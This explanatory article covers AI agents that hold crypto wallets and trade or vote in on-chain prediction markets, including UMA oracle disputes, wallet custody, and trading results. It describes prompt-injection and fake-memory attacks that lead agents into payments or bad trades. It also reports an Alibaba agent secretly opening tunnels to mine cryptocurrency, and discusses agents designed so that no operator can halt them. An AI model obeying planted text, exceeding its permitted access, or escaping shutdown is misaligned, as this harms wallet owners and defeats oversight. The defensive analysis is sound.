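# AI agents with crypto wallets in on-chain prediction markets, oracles and dispute votes

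## How on-chain markets decide what happened

In a prediction market, people trade claims on uncertain events, such as who will win an election or whether a company will release a product by a given date. Some of these markets run on blockchains, which are public ledgers where programs called smart contracts can hold money and pay it out according to their rules. Any person or program that can sign for a blockchain account, or wallet, can trade in them. Traders now include AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that choose and carry out actions towards a goal. Developers are also testing language models for deciding which claims pay. How much an agent can win or lose, honestly or dishonestly, depends on how the market decides what happened.

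### A share that pays a dollar

People trade shares in an event's outcome. In a yes/no market, a Yes share pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise, and a No share pays the reverse. Someone who buys Yes at 62 cents stands to gain 38 cents or lose 62, which is a good purchase only if the chance of a Yes is above 62%, so people read the price as a probability. All Yes shares in a market are interchangeable, and a holder can sell before the event happens. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of on-chain market designs, treats this as the main difference from a bookmaker's bet, which binds two named parties at odds fixed on the day of the bet.

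Unlike a bookmaker, who can promise a payout without having the money, an on-chain market holds the full sum from the first trade. For each dollar deposited, the contract issues one Yes share and one No share, and exactly one of the two will be worth $1 in the end. Rahman and colleagues give the general condition that the contract must always hold at least enough to cover the outcome with the largest total payout. The total for each outcome is the number of shares of each kind multiplied by what that kind would pay, added together. With 50,000 Yes shares and 50,000 No shares outstanding, the contract must hold at least $50,000.

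### Why the contract needs an oracle

A smart contract can read data already on its blockchain, such as balances and earlier transactions, but not a court ruling or a football score. *Prediction Market Resolutions Explained*, published by Chainlink, a network that supplies outside data to blockchains, says that learning the result of an outside event "requires an external trigger". The procedure that provides this trigger is called the oracle, and its final decision on a market is called the resolution. The code can guarantee that the contract pays according to the resolution, but not that the resolution is true. This limitation is called the oracle problem.

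A Yes price is an estimate of the chance that the market resolves Yes, which can differ from the chance that the event occurs. If q is the chance that the event occurs, a is the chance that a true Yes resolves as No, and b is the chance that a true No resolves as Yes, then a Yes share pays with probability q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b. When q is 2%, a is zero and b is 5%, that probability is 6.9%, more than three times the chance of the event.

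The same gap gives an attacker a motive. Once the outcome is clear, shares on the losing side trade near zero. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can buy these shares, get the oracle to report the false answer and redeem them at full value. At 2 cents a share, $2,000 buys 100,000 shares, which a false resolution makes worth $100,000.

Designers have disagreed from the start about who should decide outcomes. According to Rahman and colleagues, the two detailed designs that appeared in 2014 were Truthcoin, which put every outcome to a vote, and one from Princeton, which relied on trusted arbiters. Most outcomes are obvious, so voting on every one wastes effort. An optimistic oracle avoids this by accepting a proposed answer unless someone challenges it before a deadline.

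### One market from proposal to payout

Polymarket, which the data company Dune calls the leading on-chain prediction market, uses the optimistic oracle of UMA, a blockchain protocol with a token of the same name. An invented market titled "Will the Arden tram open to the public before 1 July?" shows the steps. Polymarket attaches rules that name the source (notices from the city's transport authority) and the end date (30 June). The rules also cover an edge case. The line must start regular passenger service, and invitation-only rides do not count. These rules determine the payout, even if the title suggests a different outcome.

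On 24 June the mayor rides the first tram and the local paper announces that the line is open. A proposer submits the answer Yes and puts up a bond, which is lost if the answer turns out wrong. Polymarket gives the typical bond as $750, payable in its own dollar token. Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* puts the reward for a correct, unchallenged answer at $2. If someone catches every wrong answer, a proposer who is right with probability p expects to make 2p − 750(1 − p) dollars, which is positive only when p is above 750/752, or about 99.7%. A proposer who also holds shares in the market may have other reasons to propose an answer quickly.

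A two-hour challenge window now opens. If nobody objects, the market resolves Yes and the Yes holders collect. But a No holder who has read the rules knows that the mayor's ride was by invitation, and disputes the proposal by posting a matching $750 bond. A disputer needs a much lower chance of being right to break even than the proposer does. Sui's *Resolution patterns*, a developer guide for another blockchain, describes a general pattern in which the loser's bond pays the winner. If the winner received the whole bond, a disputer would break even with a 50% chance of being right, and any cut the oracle kept would raise that figure.

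The right answer on 24 June is "too early". 0xkowloon's *Market Resolution* lists the four answers UMA's format allows for such questions: no (P1), yes (P2), unknown (P3) and too early (P4). P4 is for an answer that someone proposed before the market could be resolved. Liu and colleagues examined Polymarket and UMA records and found that early proposals caused more than half of the challenges, so many apparent conflicts over the truth were about timing.

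The first dispute opens a new round instead of sending the market to a vote. Someone can then propose an outcome again, with a new bond and a new two-hour window. UMA's token holders still rule on the first round, but their ruling settles only who loses that round's bond, and the market follows the newer round. Polymarket Guide's *The Resolution Process* adds that second proposals often come only after something has changed, since the old objection would otherwise still apply.

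On 29 June the Arden authority sold tickets to anyone who wanted one for one afternoon, then closed the line for repairs. On 1 July a second proposer answers No, on the ground that one afternoon is not regular service. A Yes holder thinks it is, and disputes the answer. This second dispute sends the market to a token vote, which UMA calls the Data Verification Mechanism. Before the vote there is a debate of 24 to 48 hours, in which anyone can post evidence in UMA's channels on the chat service Discord. Polymarket may also clarify the rules, though it says a clarification cannot change the fundamental intent of the question. Holders who have staked UMA tokens then have about 48 hours to vote, and they risk a penalty if they vote for the losing answer or don't vote.

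If they choose No, trading stops, each No share redeems for $1, each Yes share becomes worthless, and the second disputer loses $750. If they choose "too early", the question goes back for another proposal.

An undisputed market takes about two hours from proposal to resolution. Polymarket says a disputed one takes four to six days in total, somewhat longer than the stages add up to. That figure is an estimate because a disputed vote can roll over into a later round, according to Polymarket's developer changelog.

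The typical bond is $750, whether the market holds five thousand dollars or five million. It discourages careless answers but can hardly deter someone with a large position. To stop such a person, the market depends on disputers noticing a false answer and voters rejecting it.

### What Protocol V2 changed

In October and November 2026, Polymarket moved to a new set of contracts called Protocol V2, after pilot markets that Dune dates from 15 September. (An exchange upgrade in April 2026 was also called V2 but kept the old share tokens, and Dune's tables label Protocol V2 as "v3".) Protocol V2 kept the propose-and-dispute steps but changed who operates the systems around them.

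An adapter contract used to link Polymarket's shares to UMA's oracle. According to Polymarket, under V2 a contract named OracleAggregator takes results from several reporter modules and sends the final one to the module that holds the market. The reporter for UMA belongs to UMA. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review from July, traces a question through this reporter. Polymarket first registers the question and its rules. No money moves at this step, so that a malformed question can be rejected cheaply. UMA's automation then opens the request and sets the reward, the bond and the length of the window. A proposer answers, and after the window ends, an account with the "resolver" role settles the request. The reporter records the raw answer, and Polymarket's contracts convert it into payouts.

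ChainSecurity's *Polymarket UMASportsOracle Audit* describes an earlier Polymarket contract in which anyone could trigger settlement once the window had passed without a dispute. Only the resolver can do this in the managed version of UMA's oracle that V2 relies on, so an undisputed answer is not final until the resolver settles it. Polymarket now tells developers to expect some proposals to remain under review after their window has closed. OpenZeppelin found no critical or high-severity flaws, but noted that no on-chain rule limits how long a request can stay unresolved.

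A Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can also override the process by entering a result directly, which OpenZeppelin describes as the way to resolve a request that gets stuck. Before V2, according to ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit*, permissioned accounts could similarly resolve questions grouped into one market in an emergency. OpenZeppelin assumed in its review that all these operators are honest and competent. This is normal for a code audit, but it means that security depends on a small group of named roles as well as on bonds and votes. Anyone trying to force a false answer, with or without an AI agent, would have to get past both.

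### Other ways to settle

UMA's method is one of several in use. The table sets it beside the main alternatives.

| System | Who supplies the answer | Who decides if someone objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chainlink data feed | Data providers, combined by a fixed formula | Nobody; the formula is final |
| Kalshi | The company | The company |
| UMA, as Polymarket uses it | A proposer with a bond | Holders of staked UMA tokens |
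| Reality.eth | Anyone with a bond; a rival answer needs at least double the last bond | An arbitrator chosen in advance, if someone pays for a ruling |
| Kleros | The parties to a dispute bring it with their evidence | Jurors drawn at random from people who have staked tokens, with appeals to larger juries |
| Augur | A reporter with a stake | Token holders, who stake on rival outcomes |

Kleros is a court more than an oracle, and the designs combine: a Reality.eth question can name a Kleros court as its arbitrator.

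Where they apply, data feeds are the cleanest of these methods. Polymarket uses Chainlink for its "up or down" markets, which ask whether a price will rise over a period such as five minutes. The feed supplies a time-weighted average price at the start and another at the end, and the market resolves Up if the second is equal to or higher than the first. Until the summer of 2026, the crypto versions used a single price at each end. Polymarket then switched to averages and soon lengthened the averaging period for five-minute markets from 30 to 60 seconds, so a brief spike counts for less. *Polymarket launches 15-minute gold, silver contracts via Chainlink data feed* (Bulusu, 2026) reported in October that the method had spread to gold and silver. According to Polymarket's changelog, some currency markets settle on prices from Pyth, a competitor of Chainlink. Data feeds can't settle the Arden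 tram question, because no feed publishes whether one afternoon of ticket sales amounts to regular service.

Either an operator or a crowd must settle questions of that kind. Liu and colleagues compare the designs by the range of questions they can handle, how much work they leave to the operator, and how well they resist error and manipulation. An operator such as Kalshi can handle almost any question but has to attend to every market. A crowd with bonds takes over the routine work. Where a token vote is final, however, the protocol accepts whatever the vote decides as the correct answer, and traders who lose money to a manipulated vote cannot appeal on the facts.

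That criticism fits UMA's oracle on its own, but it fits Polymarket under V2 a little less well, because the company can technically step in with the override. Whether it would override a completed vote depends on company policy, and traders cannot count on it doing so.

### Four roles for a machine

A machine can buy and sell shares as a trader, submit an answer with a bond as a proposer, challenge an answer as a disputer, or stake UMA tokens and help decide disputed answers as a voter. Each role requires only a signature from a wallet with enough funds, and the contracts do not check who or what signed. Proposing is a partial exception. Polymarket still says that anyone can propose, but The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reported that UMA has since restricted the role to approved parties. One owner can also fill several roles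 at once. For example, a voter may hold shares in the disputed market, a case Liu and colleagues include in their security analysis.

Much of the automation already used in these markets consists of bots that follow fixed rules, not AI agents. The automation that opens requests on UMA appears to be one such bot. Another is a program that buys a Yes and a No whenever the pair costs less than $1, which requires no understanding of the question. An AI agent could in principle handle the Arden market by reading the rules, finding the authority's notice, forming a view about that one afternoon, and deciding whether to risk $750 on that view. It could also misread the rules or mistake a forged notice for a real one.

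It is hard to tell the two apart, or to tell either from a person, using the blockchain alone, since the record shows an address, an amount and a time. Evidence that an AI agent filled a role has to come from somewhere else, such as its operator or its published code. That evidence clearly shows AI agents trading today, with money in wallets they can sign for. There is less evidence of them proposing answers. Developers have built systems in which a language model researches a question and drafts the answer, but a company can submit that draft to the oracle from its own address and with its own bond, so that the company's money is at risk. For disputing and voting, the public evidence consists mainly of tests with no money at stake, in which researchers give models questions that have already been settled and compare the verdicts with the recorded outcomes.

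## How AI agents hold crypto wallets, and how they lose control of them

An AI agent that trades on Polymarket must be able to sign for a wallet, and some ways of arranging this are much safer than others. In its simplest form, a wallet is a public address and a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone who knows the number can produce signatures that the blockchain accepts for that address. The model inside an agent rarely needs to handle the key, because the model writes text and ordinary software turns some of that text into payments.

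*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) defines an autonomous financial agent as one that keeps money or a means of payment over time, plans and carries out transactions without human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges. The definition excludes fixed-rule bots, as well as "co-pilots" that prepare a transaction and wait for a person to confirm it. Without that last chance to refuse a bad payment, an autonomous agent's owner has to decide in advance what to refuse.

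### From a decision to a signed transaction

Suppose an agent holds No shares in the Arden tram market when someone proposes Yes after the mayor's ride. The agent reads the rules, concludes that an invitation-only ride doesn't count, and decides to dispute the proposal, which requires a $750 bond.

The model writes a tool call, a short structured message that picks one of the functions its program offers and fills in the details, such as which market to dispute and what bond to post. The message itself changes nothing on the blockchain, and the program has to build a transaction from it. Most dollar tokens require two transactions. The first permits the oracle's contract to take the $750 bond from the wallet, and the second files the dispute, which is when the contract takes the money. Developers often make the permission unlimited to avoid repeating the first step, and the contract can then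 take money from the wallet until someone revokes the permission.

A policy check can stop a transaction before the wallet signs it. *SoK: Security and Privacy of AI Agents for Blockchain* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) describes a validator that reviews the agent's plan before other software chooses the tools and contacts the wallet. Its example is ElizaOS, a framework for building such agents, which scores a proposed transaction on the token's performance and market conditions and blocks it if the score falls below a threshold. This can catch the purchase of a dubious token, but it can't help settle a market question such as whether an invitation-only ride counts as regular service. Some systems also ask a person for approval at this stage.

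The transaction is then signed with the key, and the program sends it to the network. On many blockchains it waits briefly in a public queue, where other traders can read it and try to get their own transactions in first. Someone could copy a well-founded dispute this way and collect the reward for it. Once the chain has executed the transaction, the agent's owner can't reverse it.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, compares blockchain transactions with ordinary requests to a web service such as a weather site. If a weather request returns wrong information, the program can try again, but a bad blockchain transaction can lose money permanently, and strangers profit from such errors. A weather service can also issue a key that only reads forecasts and cancel it later, whereas anyone who has a wallet's private key can spend its funds.

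A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, while the chain executes any valid transaction it receives. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) concludes that developers have to put policy limits between the model and the chain. Marino and Juels, in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025, since updated), point out that after a theft, issuers of dollar-backed tokens can freeze or confiscate them, and exchanges can stop a customer from cashing out. They add that thieves have ways around both.

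### Who can stop the agent, and who can steal from it

The cheapest option is to store the wallet's key in a file that the agent's program can read. A company can instead hold the key and sign when the program sends it an authorised request. A developer can also keep the key in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read.

Two other arrangements use a contract account, which is controlled by a program rather than a single key. Under standards such as ERC-4337, the program can set its own rules for which signatures to accept and what each one can authorize. For example, an owner can give the agent a key that can spend up to $1,000 a day at two named contracts, and keep a master key elsewhere. Alternatively, the account can require signatures from two of three key holders, one of which is the agent.

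| Arrangement | Who can stop the agent | Who can steal from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key in the agent's program | Whoever runs the server | Anyone who copies the key |
| Key held by a service provider | The provider, by refusing to sign; the operator, by withdrawing access | An insider or intruder at the provider; anyone with the operator's login |
| Key in secure hardware | Whoever can switch off every machine it runs on | Someone who breaks the hardware's protection |
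| Contract account with spending limits | The owner, by revoking the agent's key | A thief with the agent's key, up to the limit; a thief with the master key, without limit |
| Account needing two of three signatures | Any two signers who refuse | Any two signers who collude, or a thief with two keys |

Every row could also list a thief who misleads the model into requesting a payment. Secure hardware doesn't prevent this, because the agent can pay the thief without the key ever being exposed. A co-signer who reads each transaction before approving it might notice.

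Spending limits are the most useful of these protections because they work even when nobody knows what went wrong. If a wallet holds B dollars, the limit is D dollars per calendar day, and the theft spans k calendar days before the owner revokes the key, the loss is at most the smaller of B and kD. For example, an owner with $20,000 in a wallet and a $1,000 daily limit who takes 36 hours to notice a theft could lose up to $3,000, because 36 hours can span three calendar days. Without the limit, a thief could take the whole $20,000 in one transaction.

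The limit can also stop the agent when it is right. An agent limited to $1,000 a day can post one $750 bond but not two. If it finds two bad proposals in the same afternoon, both with two-hour challenge windows, it must leave one undisputed or contact its owner.

How well the limit protects the wallet depends on where it is enforced. If it is a line in the agent's own program, an intruder who takes over the program can delete it. A service provider can enforce the limit from outside the program, but then the owner has to trust the provider. If the wallet is a contract account, the blockchain enforces the limit against everyone except the holder of the master key, but this adds fees and another contract that may have bugs.

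### The software and the payment standards

Developers no longer have to build these parts themselves. The crypto exchange Coinbase publishes AgentKit, a set of tools that an agent's model can call to manage a wallet or deploy a smart contract. ElizaOS covers more of the agent, including its memory and its connections to social platforms. One agent built on it launches and promotes joke tokens. Marino and Juels cite the Olas Network for agents that bet on blockchain prediction markets. Some wallets now include a managed agent that users can instruct without writing code.

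Agents can also pay for things using x402, an open standard named after the web's rarely used status code 402, "payment required". When an agent requests a page or some data, the site responds with that code and a price. The agent's program signs a payment in a dollar-backed token and repeats the request, and the site sends the content. The agent needs no account or subscription with the site. A group of payment companies has introduced another open standard, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which covers crypto and other kinds of payment.

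The argument for using a blockchain here is mostly that agents may need to make very small payments. Xu (2026) notes in *The Agent Economy* that card processors charge a minimum of about 30 cents plus a percentage, while an agent might pay a tenth of a cent for one answer from a model. The fee would be 300 times the price. Blockchains built for cheap transactions charge fractions of a cent, so a forecasting agent could buy news one article at a time.

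It is less clear how much agents need this. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe all have products that let agents pay through the existing financial system, and an agent that makes one $40 purchase a day has no use for micropayments. In their August survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) find agent payments promising, but complain that the crypto industry has mainly shown that they are feasible, and ask for figures that show an advantage over the centralised alternatives. The need is clearer in on-chain prediction markets, where every trader, human or not, must have a wallet.

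### Does a wallet make an agent autonomous?

Xu argues that today's agents are tools because some person always holds the bank account, the legal identity or the keys, and that a blockchain removes the need for that person. Any program can generate a key pair without identity documents. A smart contract can hold a payment and release it on proof that the work was done, so agents don't need access to the courts. If transaction fees are low enough, agents can also buy what they need from one another.

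Allen and colleagues list the claim that a wallet makes an AI agent autonomous among the field's misconceptions, because "autonomous" means different things to AI researchers and blockchain developers. AI researchers use it for a system that acts on its own perception and learning instead of a fixed script, which their survey calls intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers use it for a program that nobody can tamper with, censor or shut down, which the survey calls execution autonomy. A wallet provides neither, since having money doesn't improve the model's judgement and the administrator can still turn off the server. The wallet gives the agent automation, meaning that it can pay without asking.

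The Arden agent, for example, has some autonomy of judgement, since nobody wrote a rule about invitation-only rides, but hardly any autonomy of execution. Its owner can stop it by closing a terminal window, and the company that hosts the server can shut it down. If the model runs on a commercial provider's computers, that provider can cut it off as well.

Marino and Juels describe an agent that acted on an aim of its own but had no such protection from shutdown, because its developers still ran it. Researchers at Alibaba found that the agent, which they were developing, had opened hidden network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had told it to.

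For execution autonomy, an agent needs a key that no person holds, code that no person can change, and computing power that no person can withdraw. Secure hardware can largely provide the first two. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), such hardware checks the code before it starts, prevents the host machine from reading its memory, protects input, and encrypts storage. It can also issue a signed certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the running program. An agent could therefore generate its key inside the protected area and keep it there, and outsiders could check that the code contains no command that gives the key to the developer.

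The operator of such an agent can't read its key or secretly rewrite its instructions, but can still shut it down. Blockchains are better than single machines at staying online, so an agent that no operator can halt has to run on machines belonging to many operators, any of which can take over when another stops. A partnership between ElizaOS and Oasis, a blockchain network of secure-hardware machines, lets developers deploy agents this way. Marino and Juels warn that if such an agent also acts under a pseudonym, there may be no way, even in principle, to identify or disable it.

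Large models run on graphics chips, but older secure hardware protects only the main processor. Newer designs also protect graphics chips, though Allen and colleagues report that the added encryption can slow AI workloads considerably. An agent can avoid this by sending its questions to an ordinary commercial model, but then it again depends on a company that can refuse to answer.

The other obstacle is money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines the term in its title as an AI system that can pay for and extend its own operation with no human involved. It accepts that today's agents still depend on computing power supplied by an operator, but treats self-funding agents as a near-term possibility. A trading agent with capital K, a monthly return r after losses, and monthly running costs c can keep paying for itself only if Kr is at least c. If computing costs $200 a month and the agent earns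 a steady 2% a month, it needs $10,000 in capital, and steady 2% returns are hard to achieve. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) sorts existing systems by how independent the agent is and by what makes others trust it, and finds them clustered around agents that assist people.

By deploying a smart contract, an ordinary agent with an ordinary wallet can already start something that nobody can stop. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that has orders to grow its holdings however it sees fit, and that launches a pyramid scheme as a contract. Its owner notices and shuts the agent down the same day, but the contract stays on the blockchain and keeps taking deposits, because in most cases nobody can delete or alter it. The execution autonomy belongs to the contract, so the agent needs only a wallet. The scenario is hypothetical, but each step uses a function that agent frameworks already offer.

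### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

In most real systems, then, a person can still stop the agent. The trouble is that money usually leaves before anyone tries to.

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by writing instructions into a web page or a message that the agent will read, which is prompt injection. An agent in prediction markets is badly exposed to it. To form a view on the Arden tram it has to read local news, comment threads and whatever people post as evidence in a dispute, all of it written by strangers and some of it by strangers with money on the outcome. (The same method can mislead an AI judge, in which case the attacker gets a false verdict instead of a transfer.)

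The best-known loss of this general kind involved AIxbt, a popular agent that held its own funds in ether. Marino and Juels report that a command injection attack in 2025 caused it to send about $100,000 worth to the attacker. "Command injection" means that the attacker got an instruction to a place where the agent would act on it, but the term doesn't specify whether a message fooled the model or the instruction came in through the operator's own controls. The two problems need different repairs, since better screening of messages wouldn't stop someone with a stolen password.

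Developers usually start by screening the text or telling the model to ignore instructions from strangers. This takes little effort and stops crude attempts. A stronger defence is to let the wallet pay only addresses on an approved list. If the list sits in a contract that the agent cannot change, no message to the agent can add an address. But the agent then can't pay anyone new, which rules out tipping people and most of what x402 is for.

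An approved list barely restricts an agent that only trades, but it also protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can take money by persuading the agent to make a bad trade. Suppose the attacker holds 10,000 Yes shares, worth a cent each, in a market that is nearly certain to resolve No. If planted text convinces the agent to buy them at 60 cents, the agent pays $6,000 through the approved exchange for $100 of shares. The owner can add a rule against paying much more than the last price, but that rule will also block purchases when the agent reads real news before anyone else, which is when a trading agent is most useful.

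### False entries in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes between conversations, which attackers can use to reach the same money more slowly. Patlan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* on ElizaOS, a framework that stores a record of successful transactions and shows it to the model each time the agent works on something new. The researchers reasoned that a model that sees past payments to an address will treat the next one as routine.

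The researchers planted false history in the agent's memory in two ways. The first requires write access to the agent's memory database. The second requires only sending the agent a message that contains the false history, which the agent then saves as part of its own record. In one test, the researchers surrounded the false history with harmless chat and ended with a question about flowers. The agent answered the question without mentioning anything else.

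The researchers planted the false entry through the chat service Discord, and it took effect when the agent later dealt with someone on X, because the agent used the same memory for both. A defence that had stopped basic prompt injection failed against these attacks because the malicious request now looked like the agent's normal behaviour. Allen and colleagues add that researchers later found similar weaknesses in agents that browse the web.

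These demonstrations by researchers show why it is hard to trace a bad payment to its cause, which may be a message that a different user sent on a different platform weeks earlier. They don't measure how often criminals use the same methods.

Secure hardware can keep a dishonest host from editing the agent's memory, and it can restrict the agent to material from authenticated sources. But a genuine social network post can still contain a planted instruction, and Allen and colleagues say in their survey that cryptography can't solve that. (One of the survey's editors, Ari Juels, is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, and authenticating sources is Chainlink's line of business.) The host can also interrupt the protected program and restore an earlier state, so that the agent forgets what it learned since then. For example, a host could restore an agent to its state before it discovered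 that a notice was forged. Researchers have built systems in which several machines keep a joint count of the agent's updates, so that a restored old state can be detected. These systems slow the agent down, and later work found that developers often connect them to blockchains incorrectly.

An agent that holds a wallet has an easier way to catch the planted notes about invented payments in the ElizaOS tests, because the blockchain already records every payment the wallet has made. The program can look up past transactions there and ignore its own notes about them. The lookup does not help with other kinds of planted notes, such as a supposed preference of the owner's. For those, a developer can keep a separate memory for each user or platform. This makes the agent safer, but it won't know on X what its owner told it on Discord.

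### Leaked keys

A thief with a copy of the private key can use the wallet without going through the model. Romandini and colleagues note that agents often need access to their users' private keys, which makes the agents worth attacking. The obvious precaution is to keep the key out of any text the model can see, so that the model can't be tricked into revealing it. The owner can also move the key to a provider or to secure hardware, or split the power to sign.

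Splitting control of a wallet among several keys can make theft much less likely. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of leaking in a given year. A wallet with a single key then has a 5% chance of being compromised. If the wallet needs two signatures out of three and leaks are independent, the chance that at least two keys leak is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. This lower risk depends on independence, which owners lose if they store two of the keys on the same server.

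If the agent holds one key and people hold the others, the agent can't act until someone is available to review the transaction. That delay is tolerable for moving savings, but it is a poor fit for a two-hour challenge window that opens at three in the morning, and unworkable for markets that resolve every five minutes. Owners can compromise by giving the agent sole control of a small trading balance and keeping the rest behind several signatures.

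*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December 2026 that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and said these posed no immediate threat. Bitcoin and most other crypto wallets use signatures based on elliptic-curve mathematics. The companies did not say whether that mathematics is affected, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

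### Plain mistakes

The largest loss that Marino and Juels describe happened without an attacker. In 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde, built with the OpenClaw agent software, sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended tip of about $100.

Programs can easily get amounts wrong on a blockchain because contracts store a token balance as a whole number of tiny units, and tokens differ in how many units make one. Ether has 18 decimal places and USDC, a widely used dollar token, has six, so a program that applies the wrong convention is off by a factor of a trillion. The transaction then usually fails for lack of funds. Smaller errors are more dangerous because the wallet may hold enough for the transaction to go through.

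A spending limit is again the natural defence, and a limit of $1,000 a day works for dollar tokens. For an obscure token, though, the wallet needs a price to distinguish a $100 transfer from a $450,000 one, and a smart contract can't look up prices without an oracle. It is safer to cap the number of tokens or ban transfers of that token entirely, but the owner has to revise a cap as prices move, and a ban would also have blocked an honest tip.

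The program can also simulate the transaction by running it against a copy of the blockchain's current state, to see the resulting balances before the transaction is signed. A simulation of the Lobstar Wilde payment would have shown hundreds of thousands of dollars leaving the wallet. Something must then compare that result with what the agent intended. If the model that made the mistake also does the comparison, it may approve the payment. As topics for future research, Algithami proposes writing the intention down first in a standard format, so that separate software can check the finished transaction against it, and keeping a record of which rule allowed each payment.

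A person can also review each transaction before approving it. If each review takes a minute, this is manageable for an agent that makes three trades a week. An agent that makes 200 a day would require more than three hours of daily review, and by the second hour the person is probably clicking "approve" without reading. It is more realistic to let small payments go through automatically and hold large ones for the owner's approval. The threshold should depend on how much the owner can afford to lose in a day.

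## AI agents as traders in prediction markets

Protecting a wallet does little good if the agent loses the money on bad bets. To make a profit, a trading agent has to buy shares for less than they pay out on average. Other traders, many of them also programs, are trying to do the same.

### From a question to an order

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had six language models trade with real money, first on Kalshi with $10,000 each and later on Polymarket as well. Every 15 to 45 minutes, the program around each model fetched current prices, credited winnings from resolved markets, and gave the model its balance, open positions, recent results and earlier notes. On Polymarket, the models found their own markets by keyword, trading volume or time left.

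The model then searches the web for evidence and estimates how likely each outcome is. It also checks the conditions under which each share pays out, since a good forecast doesn't help if the agent buys the wrong share. If the expected payout exceeds the price plus fees, the model chooses how much to buy. The program rejects any order that the account can't cover or that would put more than 15% of the account's value into one market, and sends all other orders to the exchange.

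Suppose an agent looks at the Arden tram market on 20 June, four days before the mayor's ride, when No shares cost 45 cents. It finds that a safety inspection is still unfinished and estimates a 52% chance that there will be no regular service by 30 June. That looks like an expected profit of 7 cents a share, but two things reduce it.

One is the fee. In Polymarket's crypto markets, only the trader who accepts an existing offer pays it, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026). The fee is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share price in dollars, so it is highest at 50 cents. If the tram market charges 0.04 × p(1 − p) dollars a share, the fee at 45 cents is about 1 cent a share.

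The other is the risk that the market resolves against the facts. The agent guesses that if the correct answer is No, the market has a 6% chance of resolving Yes, because voters might count the mayor's ride. If the correct answer is Yes, it guesses a 1% chance of resolving No. A No share then pays out with probability 0.52 × 0.94 + 0.48 × 0.01, or 49.4%. Subtracting the price and the fee leaves an expected profit of 3.4 cents, about half the original estimate.

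The agent can size its bet with the Kelly criterion, a rule that maximises the long-run growth of an account. Under this rule, the agent bets the fraction (w − c)/(1 − c) of its account, where w is the probability that the share pays and c is its full cost. Here the fraction is 0.034/0.54, or about 6%. The rule assumes that w is correct, so cautious traders bet less. A $300 bet from a $10,000 account buys about 650 shares. The agent gains about $350 if the market resolves No and loses $300 if it resolves Yes, for an expected profit of $22.

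That margin is thin. The agent loses money on average if the true chance of No is 48% instead of 52%, or if its own order drives the price up to 49 cents. It also can't look up the 6%, which is a guess about how strangers will read the rules.

### Olas, Omenstrat and Polystrat

The best-known agents of this kind run on Olas, an autonomous-agent protocol developed mainly by the company Valory. The older one, Omenstrat, has traded since 2023 on Omen, a prediction market on the Gnosis blockchain. According to Olas' *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026), it uses GPT-4.1, ranks the forecasting tools available to it, filters markets, and can pay for models and data through x402. Olas counts more than 13 million transactions in the wider system Omenstrat belongs to, but 10 million of them were between agents, so the total is a poor measure of how many bets the agents placed.

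Polystrat has traded on Polymarket since February 2026. Olas' *Introducing Polystrat, an AI Agent That Trades Polymarket on Autopilot* describes it as a program that runs on the user's computer and trades from a contract account the user controls. Users can earn OLAS tokens for keeping the agent active, which gives them a reason to run it even when its bets lose money.

The performance figures all come from Olas or Valory. Valory's chief executive, David Minarsch, gave several of them to CoinDesk in March for *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading*. He said that Polystrat agents had made more than 4,200 trades in about a month, that the best trade returned 376%, and that over 37% of the agents were in profit. He also said that Olas-style forecasting tools had reached 70% accuracy or higher, while models without them did no better than a coin flip. In its review of the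 first quarter, Olas (2026) put the total at nearly 14,700 trades across 1,750 markets.

The 376% return is the least informative of these numbers. A share bought for 21 cents that pays $1 returns 376%. If the price is fair, such a share pays out about one time in five, so thousands of trades should include at least one return this high.

Accuracy tells us more, but only alongside the prices paid. An agent that pays 80 cents a share and wins 70% of the time loses 10 cents a share before fees. To break even, its hit rate has to match the average price of its shares plus the fee. Accrue's *PolyPocket*, a page that tracks Polymarket wallets, lists one that won 90.6% of the time over 4,000 trades and still lost about $4,400, because it mostly bought heavy favourites. (Nothing on the page indicates whether an AI agent runs it.)

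Reported accuracy also depends on which agents are counted. Olas' *Q4 2025* (2025) reports accuracy of up to about 74% for "selected" agents. If a thousand agents each answer 50 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, the luckiest will probably get more than 70% right.

The claim most relevant to users is that 37% of agents were in profit, though this means that up to 63% were not. Minarsch says the share among humans is less than half that, and the CoinDesk article cites third-party data in which 7% to 13% of human traders come out ahead. ForkLog's *On-Chain Analysis Reveals Profitability of Polymarket Wallets* reports a figure close to the top of that range, with data from the analytics platform LayerHub showing 13.6% of about 180,000 wallets in profit. Those wallets included bots' as well as people's, and most had traded at different times from the Polystrat agents. The share in profit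 also depends on how long people have been trading, since a trader with a small disadvantage can easily be ahead after a month but is much less likely to be ahead after a year.

### Do 30% of wallets use AI agents?

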